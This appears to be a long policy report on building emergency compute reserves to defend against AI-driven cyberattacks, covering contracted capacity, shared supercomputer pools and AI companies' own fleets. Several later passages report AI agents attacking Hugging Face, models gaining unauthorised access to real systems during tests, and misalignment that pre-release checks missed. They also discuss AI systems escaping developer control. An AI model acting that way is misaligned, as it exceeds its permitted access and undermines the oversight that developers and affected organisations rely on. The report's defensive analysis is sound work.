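Too many conditions may put companies off. The House Armed Services Committee has backed a ban on Chinese-built components in data centres on military bases. The Army calls the ban unworkable and told Mother Jones that it would drive away more than $1.3 billion of private capital. The Army wants the investment, so it may be exaggerating, but the same rule would be expensive for a commercial provider that already has Chinese parts in its buildings.

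### Converting a commercial machine to secret work

Suppose a provider has pledged a cluster of 2,000 accelerators and is asked to supply it. The provider saves its customers' progress and stops their jobs. It then resets the machines and reloads their firmware from trusted copies, so that no program left by an earlier customer can monitor the next job.

The provider has to separate the government from its other customers. Software called a hypervisor divides a server among customers and prevents one from reading another's memory, while network rules keep their traffic apart. For classified work the government would probably insist on whole servers, which would leave fewer shared parts to attack. But these measures do not keep out the provider's administrators, because they control the hypervisor.

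Encrypted memory helps keep a data centre's administrators from reading a customer's data. The processor encrypts the data with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory can't read it. Nvidia introduced a version for accelerators with its H100 chip. This version encrypts data on the way to the accelerator and blocks outside access to the accelerator's memory.

Before sending anything secret, the government needs to confirm through attestation that these protections are switched on. Each chip produces a statement of the firmware and settings it is running and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A government computer checks the signature and compares the statement with an approved list. If both checks pass, it sends the keys that unlock the model and the data. A machine with altered firmware should fail and receive no keys.

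When the emergency is over, the government destroys its encryption keys, so any encrypted copies of its data become unreadable. The provider clears the accelerators' memory and reloads the firmware again. Storage drives are harder to reuse, because US rules often require drives that have held classified data to be destroyed. A contract should either keep such data off the provider's drives or include the price of new ones.

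Software can do much of the conversion in hours, but staffing takes longer. An accelerator can fail at any hour, and the technician who opens the server normally needs a security clearance if the work is classified. The background investigation can take months. Providers would have to get enough technicians cleared beforehand and keep them on the payroll, which is a good argument for certifying a few buildings thoroughly instead of hoping to convert any building when needed.

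### Whether software is safe enough

Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof. She also notes that commercial data centres have weaker physical security and may employ foreign nationals. Those weaknesses make software controls easier to defeat, because some attacks on encrypted memory require physical access, and a bribed technician could carry them out. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated one such attack, called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and used stolen keys to fake attestations.

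She answers that the risk may be worth taking in a fast-moving crisis, since commercial GPUs could cut the time to retrain a vital model from weeks to days. She expects the gap between software and physical separation to narrow as chips and controls improve. She cites Google Cloud as a precedent because it already uses software separation to host sensitive government information.

That information is unclassified, so the precedent covers an easier case. Carroll gives no calculation for "days versus weeks" either, but the claim is plausible, since a job that takes 1,000 chips three weeks would take 10,000 chips about two days if it divided well among them. Her trade-off makes most sense for data that soon loses its value, such as drone footage, and much less for a list of informants, which would still be dangerous in an enemy's hands ten years later.

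*Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the think tank FPRI, reports that two of the Pentagon's main networks for cloud computing and command already depend on the same commercial power and server systems as private industry. A failure at a large provider could therefore already affect the military, though sharing a power supply is a smaller risk than sharing a server.

### What carries over to AI threats

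A contracted reserve for most civilian defenders would be easier to run than the military version, because they have less to hide than an army and ordinary commercial security would be close to sufficient. The maintainers of an open-source encryption library already publish their code, and need to keep secret only the flaws they have found but not yet fixed. A hospital investigating an intrusion must keep patient records private, but commercial providers already do this for health companies. Searching for antibodies against a new pathogen may involve some sensitive data, but rarely state secrets.

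The work is also easier to divide, because a search for flaws doesn't need one large cluster. The government could contract with several providers and take a little capacity from each. Fewer customers would then lose an entire cluster, and the reserve would still work if one provider failed.

Commercial contracts are less suited to research on an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, because that research requires the model's weights. If the system had broken into the provider's network, the provider's machines would be the wrong place to study it. The small government vault that the Federation of American Scientists paper proposes suits this research better.

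### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union has built a contracted reserve for cyber defence, though it supplies expert help instead of chips. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, private security companies commit in advance to help with serious incidents. That August, the European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the reserve for three years.

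The cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams of EU member states can request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, as can CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. Some countries outside the EU can also ask, if their agreement to join the Digital Europe funding programme provides for it. A hospital under attack cannot ask directly. The incident must be significant or large-scale, and the help supplements the country's own response.

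A member state applies through its national contact point, describing who is affected, what damage is likely, what it has done so far and what help it wants. If several requests arrive together, their priority depends on the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of spread across borders. The applicant should have an answer within 48 hours.

If nobody needs the services that the EU has paid for, the companies can provide preparedness work instead, such as testing an organisation's defences. A compute contract could avoid wasting money in the same way, by using uncalled hours to look for flaws in widely used public software. It would need a queue of useful work ready every day, because spare computing hours can't be saved for an exercise in December as a consultant's unused days can.

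The 48-hour limit is acceptable for an investigation that will last weeks, but for an attack that spreads in an afternoon, the rules would have to include advance approval for some requests.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

A provider might refuse to sign a contract, or sign one and then delay. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government proceed without the provider's consent by placing priority orders, which a company must generally accept and put ahead of its other business. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so responding to an attack on hospitals or power grids could qualify.

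The company is still paid, and the Act protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays. Normally it has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the priority rating, but after a disaster the government can demand an answer in as little as six hours. In April 2020 the health department used the Act to contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

Providers already sell cloud computing, so a priority order for it is easier to imagine than one for a car company to make ventilators. An order could move a government job to the front of the queue, but it couldn't give technicians security clearances, certify the building or install a model that the developer had not licensed. A company can also reject an order it can't fill by the date requested. An order might work well for a software maintainer who needs 5,000 ordinary GPUs tonight, but it would come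 too late for classified data unless someone had already prepared the site.

The government has used other parts of the Act for the industry's benefit. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes two determinations that President Trump issued in April 2026 on electricity grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. Both rest on section 303, which lets the government pay for more production capacity but doesn't give anyone's order priority.

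Contracts and compulsion can also work together. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet grew out of the Defense Production Act, according to Air Mobility Command, yet airlines join by contract and usually fly voluntarily. A compute reserve could likewise start with contracts, offering a negotiated price and a prepared site to providers that sign, and use priority orders for the rest.

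## The case for a shared pool of public and private machines

Members of a pool lend machines they already run, so a pool requires no purchase or priority order. The best argument for a pool is that one has worked. In March 2020, the owners of some of the world's fastest supercomputers opened them to COVID-19 researchers about two weeks after the idea came up. The US government has been trying to make the arrangement permanent ever since.

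### Two weeks in March 2020

When the pandemic reached the United States, national laboratories, universities and cloud companies began separately offering computing time to researchers. IBM proposed a single point of entry, according to *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, an account by Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped to organise the consortium. IBM started exploring the idea on 11 March and took it to the White House on 17 March. The consortium's website opened on 23 March, the first proposal arrived the next day, and the first project started on 26 March.

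The members could move this fast because each agreed only to a simple statement of intent, under which it would provide machines and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others. They also borrowed an application system from XSEDE, a National Science Foundation project that shared supercomputers among US researchers. XSEDE already handled nearly 2,000 requests for machine time a year, and its staff had a version ready for the consortium within days.

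Researchers applied through the website and could ask for a particular machine. Scientific reviewers considered how much each project might help against COVID-19, whether the method was feasible, how much computing the project needed, whether it needed a supercomputer at all, and whether the team had experience with one. A second committee, drawn from the members that supplied the machines, matched each recommended project to a suitable machine. The researcher then signed up with the machine's host, the only stage that required a signed agreement. Sign-up typically took a day or two, which was faster than the organisers had expected.

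The consortium began with over 300 petaflops of capacity. By October 2021 it had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. About 9,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips match the whole consortium's peak speed at the high precision that physical simulations need, and the largest AI data centres of 2026 contain many more chips than that. Even a pool of research machines that is large by scientific standards is therefore small by those of the AI industry.

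The 600 petaflops was the combined speed of the machines members offered access to, which is much more than the projects can have used. The consortium had no time to connect the machines to a common accounting system, so the organisers lacked usage data and actual use is unclear.

### What the projects produced

By the end of 2021 the consortium had supported over 115 projects, which had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other results. Brase and colleagues pick out about ten, including these four:

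| Task | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening compounds against the virus's proteins (University of Tennessee) | Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Google's cloud | Three already approved drugs that made live virus less infectious in tests |
| Finding drugs that work in pairs (Mount Sinai) | Summit | About 10 promising pairs from 35 billion predictions, with laboratory tests under way |
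| Splitting a ventilator between patients with different lungs (Duke University) | Microsoft's cloud | An airflow model that supported an application for emergency use |
| Forecasting demand for hospital beds (University of California San Diego) | San Diego Supercomputer Center | County forecasts on the state health department's website |

The organisers nevertheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". They wanted a permanent reserve, so this admission carries some weight. Projects on basic science and drug discovery did well because those researchers had used supercomputers for years. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, were less successful. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, patient data was hard to get, and the consortium had weak links to front-line medicine.

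Most defenders against an AI threat would resemble the patient-care teams. A hospital's security staff or the volunteers who maintain an encryption library may never have used a supercomputer, so they would be at a disadvantage in a review that rewards such experience. They would need either a commercial cloud, which works much like the systems they already know, or an engineer from the pool to run the job for them.

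### The price of lending

In its 2021 blueprint, the National Science and Technology Council reported that shifting machines to pandemic work had put other science and engineering projects on hold, and it worried about the effect on long-term competitiveness. Staff ran the consortium on top of their other duties and had to invent procedures as they went. The council gives no figures for the delay or the extra work, though both would probably be worse in a second emergency. Members of the 2020 consortium felt urgency about a disease that threatened all of them, and many might lend less if the victims were three hospital groups.

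The lack of formal agreements on intellectual property also limited the consortium to open work that researchers could publish. Companies developing treatments could not bring their private data or keep their results.

The restriction would rule out much of the work that AI defenders need. The council concluded that the consortium model, which supported only fundamental research, was inadequate for many of the most important uses of a reserve, including cybersecurity. The encryption library's maintainers, for instance, could not publish flaws they had not yet repaired.

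The blueprint partly repeats the mistake. It proposes a reserve that goes beyond fundamental research, but still calls for every user to submit a plan for releasing their project's data and code to the public. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a member of the consortium, had suggested allowing a delay before release. A delay would be enough for the maintainers if it lasted until most users had installed the repair. A hospital could never release the login records from an intrusion, so it would need an exemption.

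### The 2021 blueprint

The council's proposal, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, keeps the consortium's basic design and adds the preparation it lacked. Members would supply software, data and experts as well as machines, and scientists and engineers working on a crisis would apply to use these resources. A permanent programme office would negotiate terms for payment and rapid access with members beforehand, and would keep staff ready to review proposals and help new users. After a crisis, the office would return the machines to their normal work and record what went wrong.

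The blueprint offers federally funded centres a bigger machine as an incentive to join. Suppose an agency plans to buy 1,000 accelerators. The reserve pays for 200 more, and the agency uses all 1,200 for its own research in ordinary times. In an emergency, it must hand over a much larger share than the reserve paid for. The blueprint doesn't set that share, but if it were half, the reserve would get 600 accelerators for the price of 200. The agency's researchers would lose half their capacity during the crisis, but they would have had the extra 200 accelerators until then.

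The council estimates that the programme office would cost $2 million a year, and the software platform connecting members' machines another $2 million. Extra capacity would cost 20 per cent of an agency's annual spending on computing resources, a proportion the council bases on agencies' experience with similar schemes. For an agency with an annual budget of $100 million for machines, that would be $20 million. The council doesn't add up the agencies' spending, so it gives no total cost for the reserve. It also leaves open how to pay commercial cloud companies, which own far more accelerators than the agencies do.

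The blueprint does not specify what would trigger the reserve's activation. The programme office would write the criteria for starting and stopping, with sample scenarios, and a separate federal oversight body would approve them. When an event met the criteria, the office would begin the approval process for activation. It could also ask the oversight body to activate the reserve for an unforeseen crisis, which could include one caused by a misbehaving AI system. But the blueprint sets no deadline for an answer, and an attack that spreads in an afternoon could be over before the two bodies agreed.

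Part of the vagueness comes from how little advice the council received. Its public request for ideas drew seven responses, one of them from the consortium's own executive committee. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which gave the most demanding answer, argued that members should not be free to refuse when their machines matched a need. It also warned that the crisis itself might put some of the reserve out of action. Spreading the pool over many sites reduces that danger in an earthquake, but in a cyberattack the platform connecting the sites could be the weak point.

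The council wanted at least one exercise a year. Members would practise moving machines to emergency work, test the software, and introduce the people who run the computers to those who manage disasters.

### A gas leak and a volcano

The exercise that the pilot office lists took place almost three years later, on 21 August 2024. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people only talk through an imaginary crisis. Cohen and Patel (2024) report in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* that their policy institute brought together 20 experts in Washington. Most came from federal agencies and national laboratories, including the Department of Defense, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the disaster agency FEMA. A few came from universities, and no company took part.

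The organisers chose one man-made disaster and one natural one. In the first, a huge quantity of liquefied natural gas leaks into the Chesapeake Bay. In the second, Mount Rainier erupts in Washington State, and participants consider the situation after one week and again after six months. Both disasters would require new research using large computers. In an AI emergency, unlike these two, a human or AI opponent may adapt to the response.

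For each scenario, the participants did three exercises. First, they moved between four charts and added notes on the resources their agencies could offer, the likely users, the standards for choosing between requests, and the legal powers they had or lacked. Then they discussed what they would need from one another, how private data would affect cooperation, and how the reserve should shut down. Finally, each person named steps that they or the reserve could take immediately to get 15 per cent of the way to a solution.

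The main finding was about legal permission. According to Cohen and Patel, agencies can solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly if they try. Getting the authority to join the reserve, or to share resources with another agency, can take months even in a crisis, and may require a new law or an order from the executive. Notes from the charts give a good idea of the obstacles:

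- NASA would need emergency authority to give its resources to people who were not already in its systems.
- The National Institutes of Health would need it to open restricted data to new users.
- Only Defense Department users with security clearances could run jobs on the department's supercomputers. It could offer models to outsiders, but its own users would have to run them.
- The governing documents of some research facilities did not make clear that emergency response was part of their mission.

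These obstacles would be just as serious in an AI emergency. A software maintainer, for example, is unlikely to have an account with NASA or a security clearance. Agencies can remove many of the obstacles in advance, at little cost, by changing their rules and signing agreements. The participants disagreed on whether agencies should sign with each other or directly with the reserve. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, but only ten if each signed with the reserve.

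The group did not settle what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and everyone agreed that the reserve should not open for all of them. It should open more often than once per pandemic, but the group did not decide how often. The participants also discussed whether it should support research, such as predicting how ash will change the climate, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes. Operational work needs answers within hours and programs that already run, so the choice affects almost every other part of the design. NITRD (2025), the federal computing research programme that sponsored the exercise, presented this open question as a strength when it told its newsletter readers that the reserve "can work across crises of different scales and functions".

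### The pilot office since 2025

NITRD also hosts the reserve's pilot programme office. Its first manager, Ann Schwartz, had the task of planning the permanent office's structure, policies and processes, according to her NITRD staff profile.

The office's next public step was DECIDE, a workshop on computing for urgent decisions held on 4 and 5 March 2025. Researchers and officials met staff from companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The organisers' *DECIDE Workshop Report* (Arthur, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists cyberattacks and pandemics among the emergencies the reserve should handle. It recommends exercises about twice a year, with permanent teams to prepare them and several months of analysis after each one. An exercise should test, among other things, whether the right models are in the right place and whether a response would be possible in the time available, which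 might be ten minutes or three months.

The report also shows that little of the reserve existed. It refers to "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, and calls for investment in buying and installing its core resources. The organisers recommend that a consortium or centre coordinate the work, starting by defining how the reserve is governed. The 2021 blueprint had already assigned these jobs to a programme office.

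As of February 2026, the pilot office's page on the NITRD website listed only two activities, the 2024 exercise and the 2025 workshop. The office's goals include standby infrastructure with resources in position and access rules approved in advance, but the page lists no machines, no amount of computing time and no provider that has committed any. On the public evidence, the office coordinates discussion but has no computing capacity to release. If the president called on it for extra compute in an AI crisis, as the Federation of American Scientists paper suggests, it would first have to ask providers to volunteer some.

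The pilot office's membership would also need to change. Its members include the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the federal defence of civilian networks, answered the council's request for ideas in 2021. But it does not appear among the office's members or the organisations at the 2024 exercise, although cybersecurity was one of the uses the consortium model could not serve.

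The National AI Research Resource, a better-established pool, could supply some of what the office lacks. It started as a pilot in January 2024, with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The National Science Foundation is now making it permanent, with an operations centre to coordinate the providers and train users (Government Executive, 2026). Brase and colleagues regretted that the consortium had no such standing staff. The research pool's providers would have to accept emergency terms, but adding a clause to existing agreements would be easier than recruiting a second set of members.

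### How an emergency job gets onto a full machine

Even with every agreement signed, an emergency job arrives at a machine that is already busy. On a supercomputer, a program called a scheduler puts users' jobs in a queue and starts each one when enough processors are free. A long queue makes efficient use of the machine because few processors stand idle, but a defender cannot afford the wait. Urgent computing, the practice of getting results before a deadline after which they would be useless, depends on exempting some jobs from the queue's usual rules.

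The least disruptive method is to move the emergency job to the front of the queue but let the jobs already running finish. Suppose a machine has 1,000 accelerators running 24-hour jobs that end at evenly spaced times. An emergency job that needs 500 accelerators at once would wait 12 hours, and the accelerators that became free in the meantime would have to stand idle or run very short jobs. A search for software flaws could avoid the wait by starting on the first free accelerators and spreading to others as they became available.

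A faster method is to suspend the running jobs. The scheduler freezes them, runs the emergency job and then resumes them from the same point, so their owners lose time but no work. However, a frozen job normally keeps its data in the accelerator's memory, and an AI model can fill most of that memory, so the emergency job might not have room to load its own model.

The scheduler can also kill the running jobs, which clears the memory at once. How much work this destroys depends on when each job last saved its progress. Large training runs save regularly because hardware often fails. If a run on 1,000 accelerators saves once an hour, killing it at a random moment wastes half an hour of work on average, or 500 chip-hours. A day-long emergency would take another 24,000 chip-hours from the same run, so the lost progress is a small part of the total. A job that never saves has to start again from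 the beginning. Many schedulers can send a warning a few minutes before they kill a job, which is often enough time for a well-written program to save.

The best-known system for deciding who may do this was SPRUCE, the Special Priority and Urgent Computing Environment. Pete Beckman and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built it in the 2000s for TeraGrid, a network of US research supercomputers. They took the idea from the government's emergency telephone cards, which let officials get calls through a congested network.

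In SPRUCE, a trusted scientist received a "right-of-way token", a code similar to a password, before any emergency. Whoever issued it decided which machines it would work on, how urgent a job it could support, how long an emergency session could last and when the code would expire. When a storm or an epidemic threatened, the scientist entered the code on a website to open a session and named the colleagues who could use it. They then submitted their jobs, marking each with one of three levels of urgency. The supercomputer's software checked that the session was open and that the person submitting the job was on the list, then applied the local rule for that level.

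Each centre wrote its own rules and could, for instance, put moderately urgent jobs at the front of the queue and kill other jobs only for the most urgent. This let owners join without giving up control of their machines, a great advantage in a voluntary pool. The designers also wanted teams to keep their programs in "warm standby" by testing them regularly on every machine they might use, because a program that worked last year can fail after a software update.

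SPRUCE also removed a delay that the 2021 blueprint would bring back. Users were approved before an emergency, so anyone with a code could start work without waiting for a committee. A reserve against AI threats could give such codes to a few national cyber teams and public health laboratories, and limit how much each could use before an official reviewed the case. It would have to guard the codes well, because an attacker who stole one could clear everyone else's work from a supercomputer or run his own work on it.

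Some centres may prefer to keep emergency work off their main machines. ETP4HPC's *HPC for Urgent Decision-Making*, a 2022 white paper from a European supercomputing association, argues that the usual long-term arrangements for scheduled, exclusive use do not suit urgent decisions. It suggests that centres could run two kinds of cluster, one for the ordinary queue and one for interactive and rapidly changing work. The second cluster would be quicker to take over, but probably only if it ran below full capacity. Each hour of work on it would therefore cost more.

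Europe already has a legal basis for emergency access. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers together with European countries, and the EU receives a share of the time on each machine in proportion to what it paid. Under the 2021 regulation that set up the current undertaking, the EU can ask for direct access to its share for critical emergency services, crisis management, or security and defence, and the undertaking's executive director must grant it. So the EU doesn't have to persuade volunteers, which the consortium had to do in 2020. But the right covers only the EU's share of the time, and a hospital or software maintainer would have to convince the EU to ask.

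## The case for redirecting AI companies' own compute

Supporters of redirection argue that AI companies' own machines are the best reserve available, because an emergency would require only reassigning some of them to defence. The accelerators already have power and cooling, engineers run them day and night, and the companies' best models are loaded. A supercomputing centre that agrees to help still has to install a model, get the developer's permission to run it and teach defenders to use it. An AI company has already done most of this work.

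Suppose a company is training a new model on 50,000 accelerators when attackers begin to exploit a flaw in hospital software. The company saves its progress, stops the training run, and uses the same machines to run a finished model for defenders. A 240,000 chip-hour job would occupy a reserve of 1,000 accelerators for ten days, but these machines could finish it in about five hours if the work divided evenly among them. The switch requires no new chips, though it does need some engineering because companies set up training clusters differently from the machines that serve customers.

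No company is known to have promised to redirect its own compute to defence in an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI do something similar outside emergencies by giving selected defenders cheap or early access to models that can find and exploit software flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it gave the model to defenders and held back a general release. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, to use on their own code and on open-source software.

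Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Shared equally among about 50 organisations, the credits would come to $2 million each. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. At those prices, $2 million would pay for the model to read 40 billion tokens and write 8 billion. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it sets the price.

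In June the company added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the agency that runs the EU's cyber reserve, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect makes sense for repairing widely used software, but it leaves out a single hospital with an intruder in its network.

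### Who goes first when capacity runs short

Before the June expansion, the White House had objected to Anthropic's April proposal to add about 70 organisations. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials were worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new organisations without hindering the government's own use. The NSA was among the agencies already using the model. The Edge Singapore reported that an administration official confirmed the opposition, but the account of the compute concern relies on the Journal's unnamed sources.

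About a month later, after weeks of work with the government, Anthropic added twice as many organisations as it had first proposed. It didn't say in its announcement where the extra capacity came from. Anthropic and the government, its most powerful customer, had settled the order of priority in private. That may work for a programme lasting months, but in an emergency defenders would need to know the order beforehand.

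On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top level of a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards that make its models refuse some security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

| Level | Who may apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Two days |
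| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants must prove their identity and attest that they use security measures such as multi-factor login. Anthropic normally keeps records of what they do with the models, and may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. The hospital could apply for Defense Access, but it should do so before an intruder gets in. If it used Mythos through an outside cloud provider, it would wait about five more business days for the model after the two-day review. A security firm working on the hospital's behalf would need a separate approval, which takes about a week.

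### Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026, OpenAI named the first participants in its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and offered $10 million in credits (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Members of Daybreak Blue use OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals for defensive work. Individuals can join if they have a paid account, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Daybreak Red adds models built for cybersecurity and is open only to approved organisations.

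Daybreak members don't all get the strongest model on the same terms. OpenAI's flagship, Astra, can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of that ability, OpenAI at first gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Blue members can use Astra only with its standard safeguards, which may stop legitimate defensive work. A company's fleet does come loaded with the strongest models, but many defenders would get a restricted version.

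In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. That is about $5.5 million a day, although OpenAI says the sum also covers training and technical support. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Anthropic has a smaller fund of $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

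After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. This is the closest either company has come to releasing a reserve. State and utility teams used this support to check code and settings, write fixes and confirm that they worked, while water service continued. OpenAI doesn't say how soon after the attacks the help arrived.

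Credits lower the price of a service but don't reserve machines, so a utility with $1 million in credits would still have to wait if paying customers were using every accelerator. OpenAI warns that Daybreak access is limited and that no contract or purchase guarantees it. Neither company promises defenders a fixed amount of compute in an emergency.

### Moving compute out of risky research

The proposal by Fist and colleagues to give companies incentives to shift resources away from dangerous research comes from a longer report that the Institute for Progress (IFP) published in August 2026. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. IFP is concerned that AI abilities could jump as sharply as they did with Mythos, but every week or even every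 day, which would leave no time to prepare defences.

Once automated research crossed a threshold, a company would move compute and staff off its riskiest projects. Some would go to deployment, running existing models for more users and building new applications. The rest would go to research that makes models safer or society more resilient, for example against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. The accelerators would stay in use, and the company could still earn money from those it moved to deployment.

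The think tank leaves the threshold to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would define unacceptable risk after consulting AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. Several measurements could help to define it:

- how much research a company delegates to AI systems, and how often people review it
- how much compute goes to experiments that AI systems designed
- how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones

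A company might cross the line, for instance, if people no longer reviewed most experiments and its internal models improved as much in a week as they once did in six months.

Companies hold most of these figures, and outsiders may interpret the same trend differently. The IFP report notes that Anthropic's testing suggested faster progress since Mythos, whereas Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent speed-up as of August. If officials had been waiting for progress to reach a threshold speed, they would have had conflicting evidence about whether it had.

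Crossing the threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving compute. IFP argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate the move, and that the government lacks the institutions to do it. CAISI's guidelines would include a plan for transferring researchers and machines while keeping the companies commercially viable, but IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance. The arrangement might suit a danger that builds over months, but not a fast-moving attack.

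The incentive is also vague. One option IFP mentions is for CAISI to sign contracts with AI companies that include subsidies for their safety teams' compute. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work, including about 184 staff, and expects managing a real shift to take much more. OpenAI's plan for Daybreak would use up that amount in about 15 days. A subsidy from CAISI's budget could pay for some safety research but could not persuade a company to give up a large training run.

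### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on this work over four years, according to its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after both of the team's leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said the company never delivered the promised compute. According to Quartz's summary of Kahn's reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

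The wording was part of the trouble. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. If the company had secured 100,000 accelerators by July 2023, the team would get 20,000 on the first reading and 5,000 on the second. If the company then grew to a million accelerators, even 20,000 would be 2 per cent of the total. The New Yorker's figure might therefore exaggerate the shortfall, depending on which total it uses. But growth doesn't explain why leaders refused the team's requests while the company was adding machines.

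In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The training pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless slowed their work that year, and their accounts show what they did with staff and machines when they were worried.

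After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held its largest planned run until 28 August. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems before other research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the model activity it checks. OpenAI was also increasing the compute for research into how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

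In April, Anthropic began redirecting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

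The public did not learn of that pause until 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed it. On 19 August the company was still saying that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

These episodes are good evidence that an AI company can change its priorities within weeks, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for anyone else, because most of the work protected the company's own systems. Neither company reported how many chip-hours its pauses freed or mentioned giving any to outside defenders. Anthropic's exit criteria would be worth copying in a reserve contract.

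### When the company is the source of the emergency

A misbehaving model could disable the reserve meant to help contain it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. If OpenAI had promised those clusters to outside defenders, the defenders would have lost them during the emergency.

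Defenders might also be unable to trust the model. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A hospital that gives a model access to its network to remove an intruder could be letting in a second one. The company would also be investigating its own product, and would have an interest in finding that the problem was small.

Its commercial interests would matter in other emergencies too. In early 2026, ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). While chips are scarce, a company that gives accelerators to defenders can't use them for paying customers or its next model. Free credits are easier to justify, because some recipients will become customers. OpenAI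 doesn't treat its own fleet as enough for national security, since Lehane asked Congress for compute under government control.

A binding contract would deal with some of these problems. It could specify the chip-hours per day, the chip generation, the delivery deadline and the penalty for failing to deliver. Any of those terms would have made the 20 per cent pledge easier to enforce. But a contract can't make a model safe to use when its developer has lost control of it.

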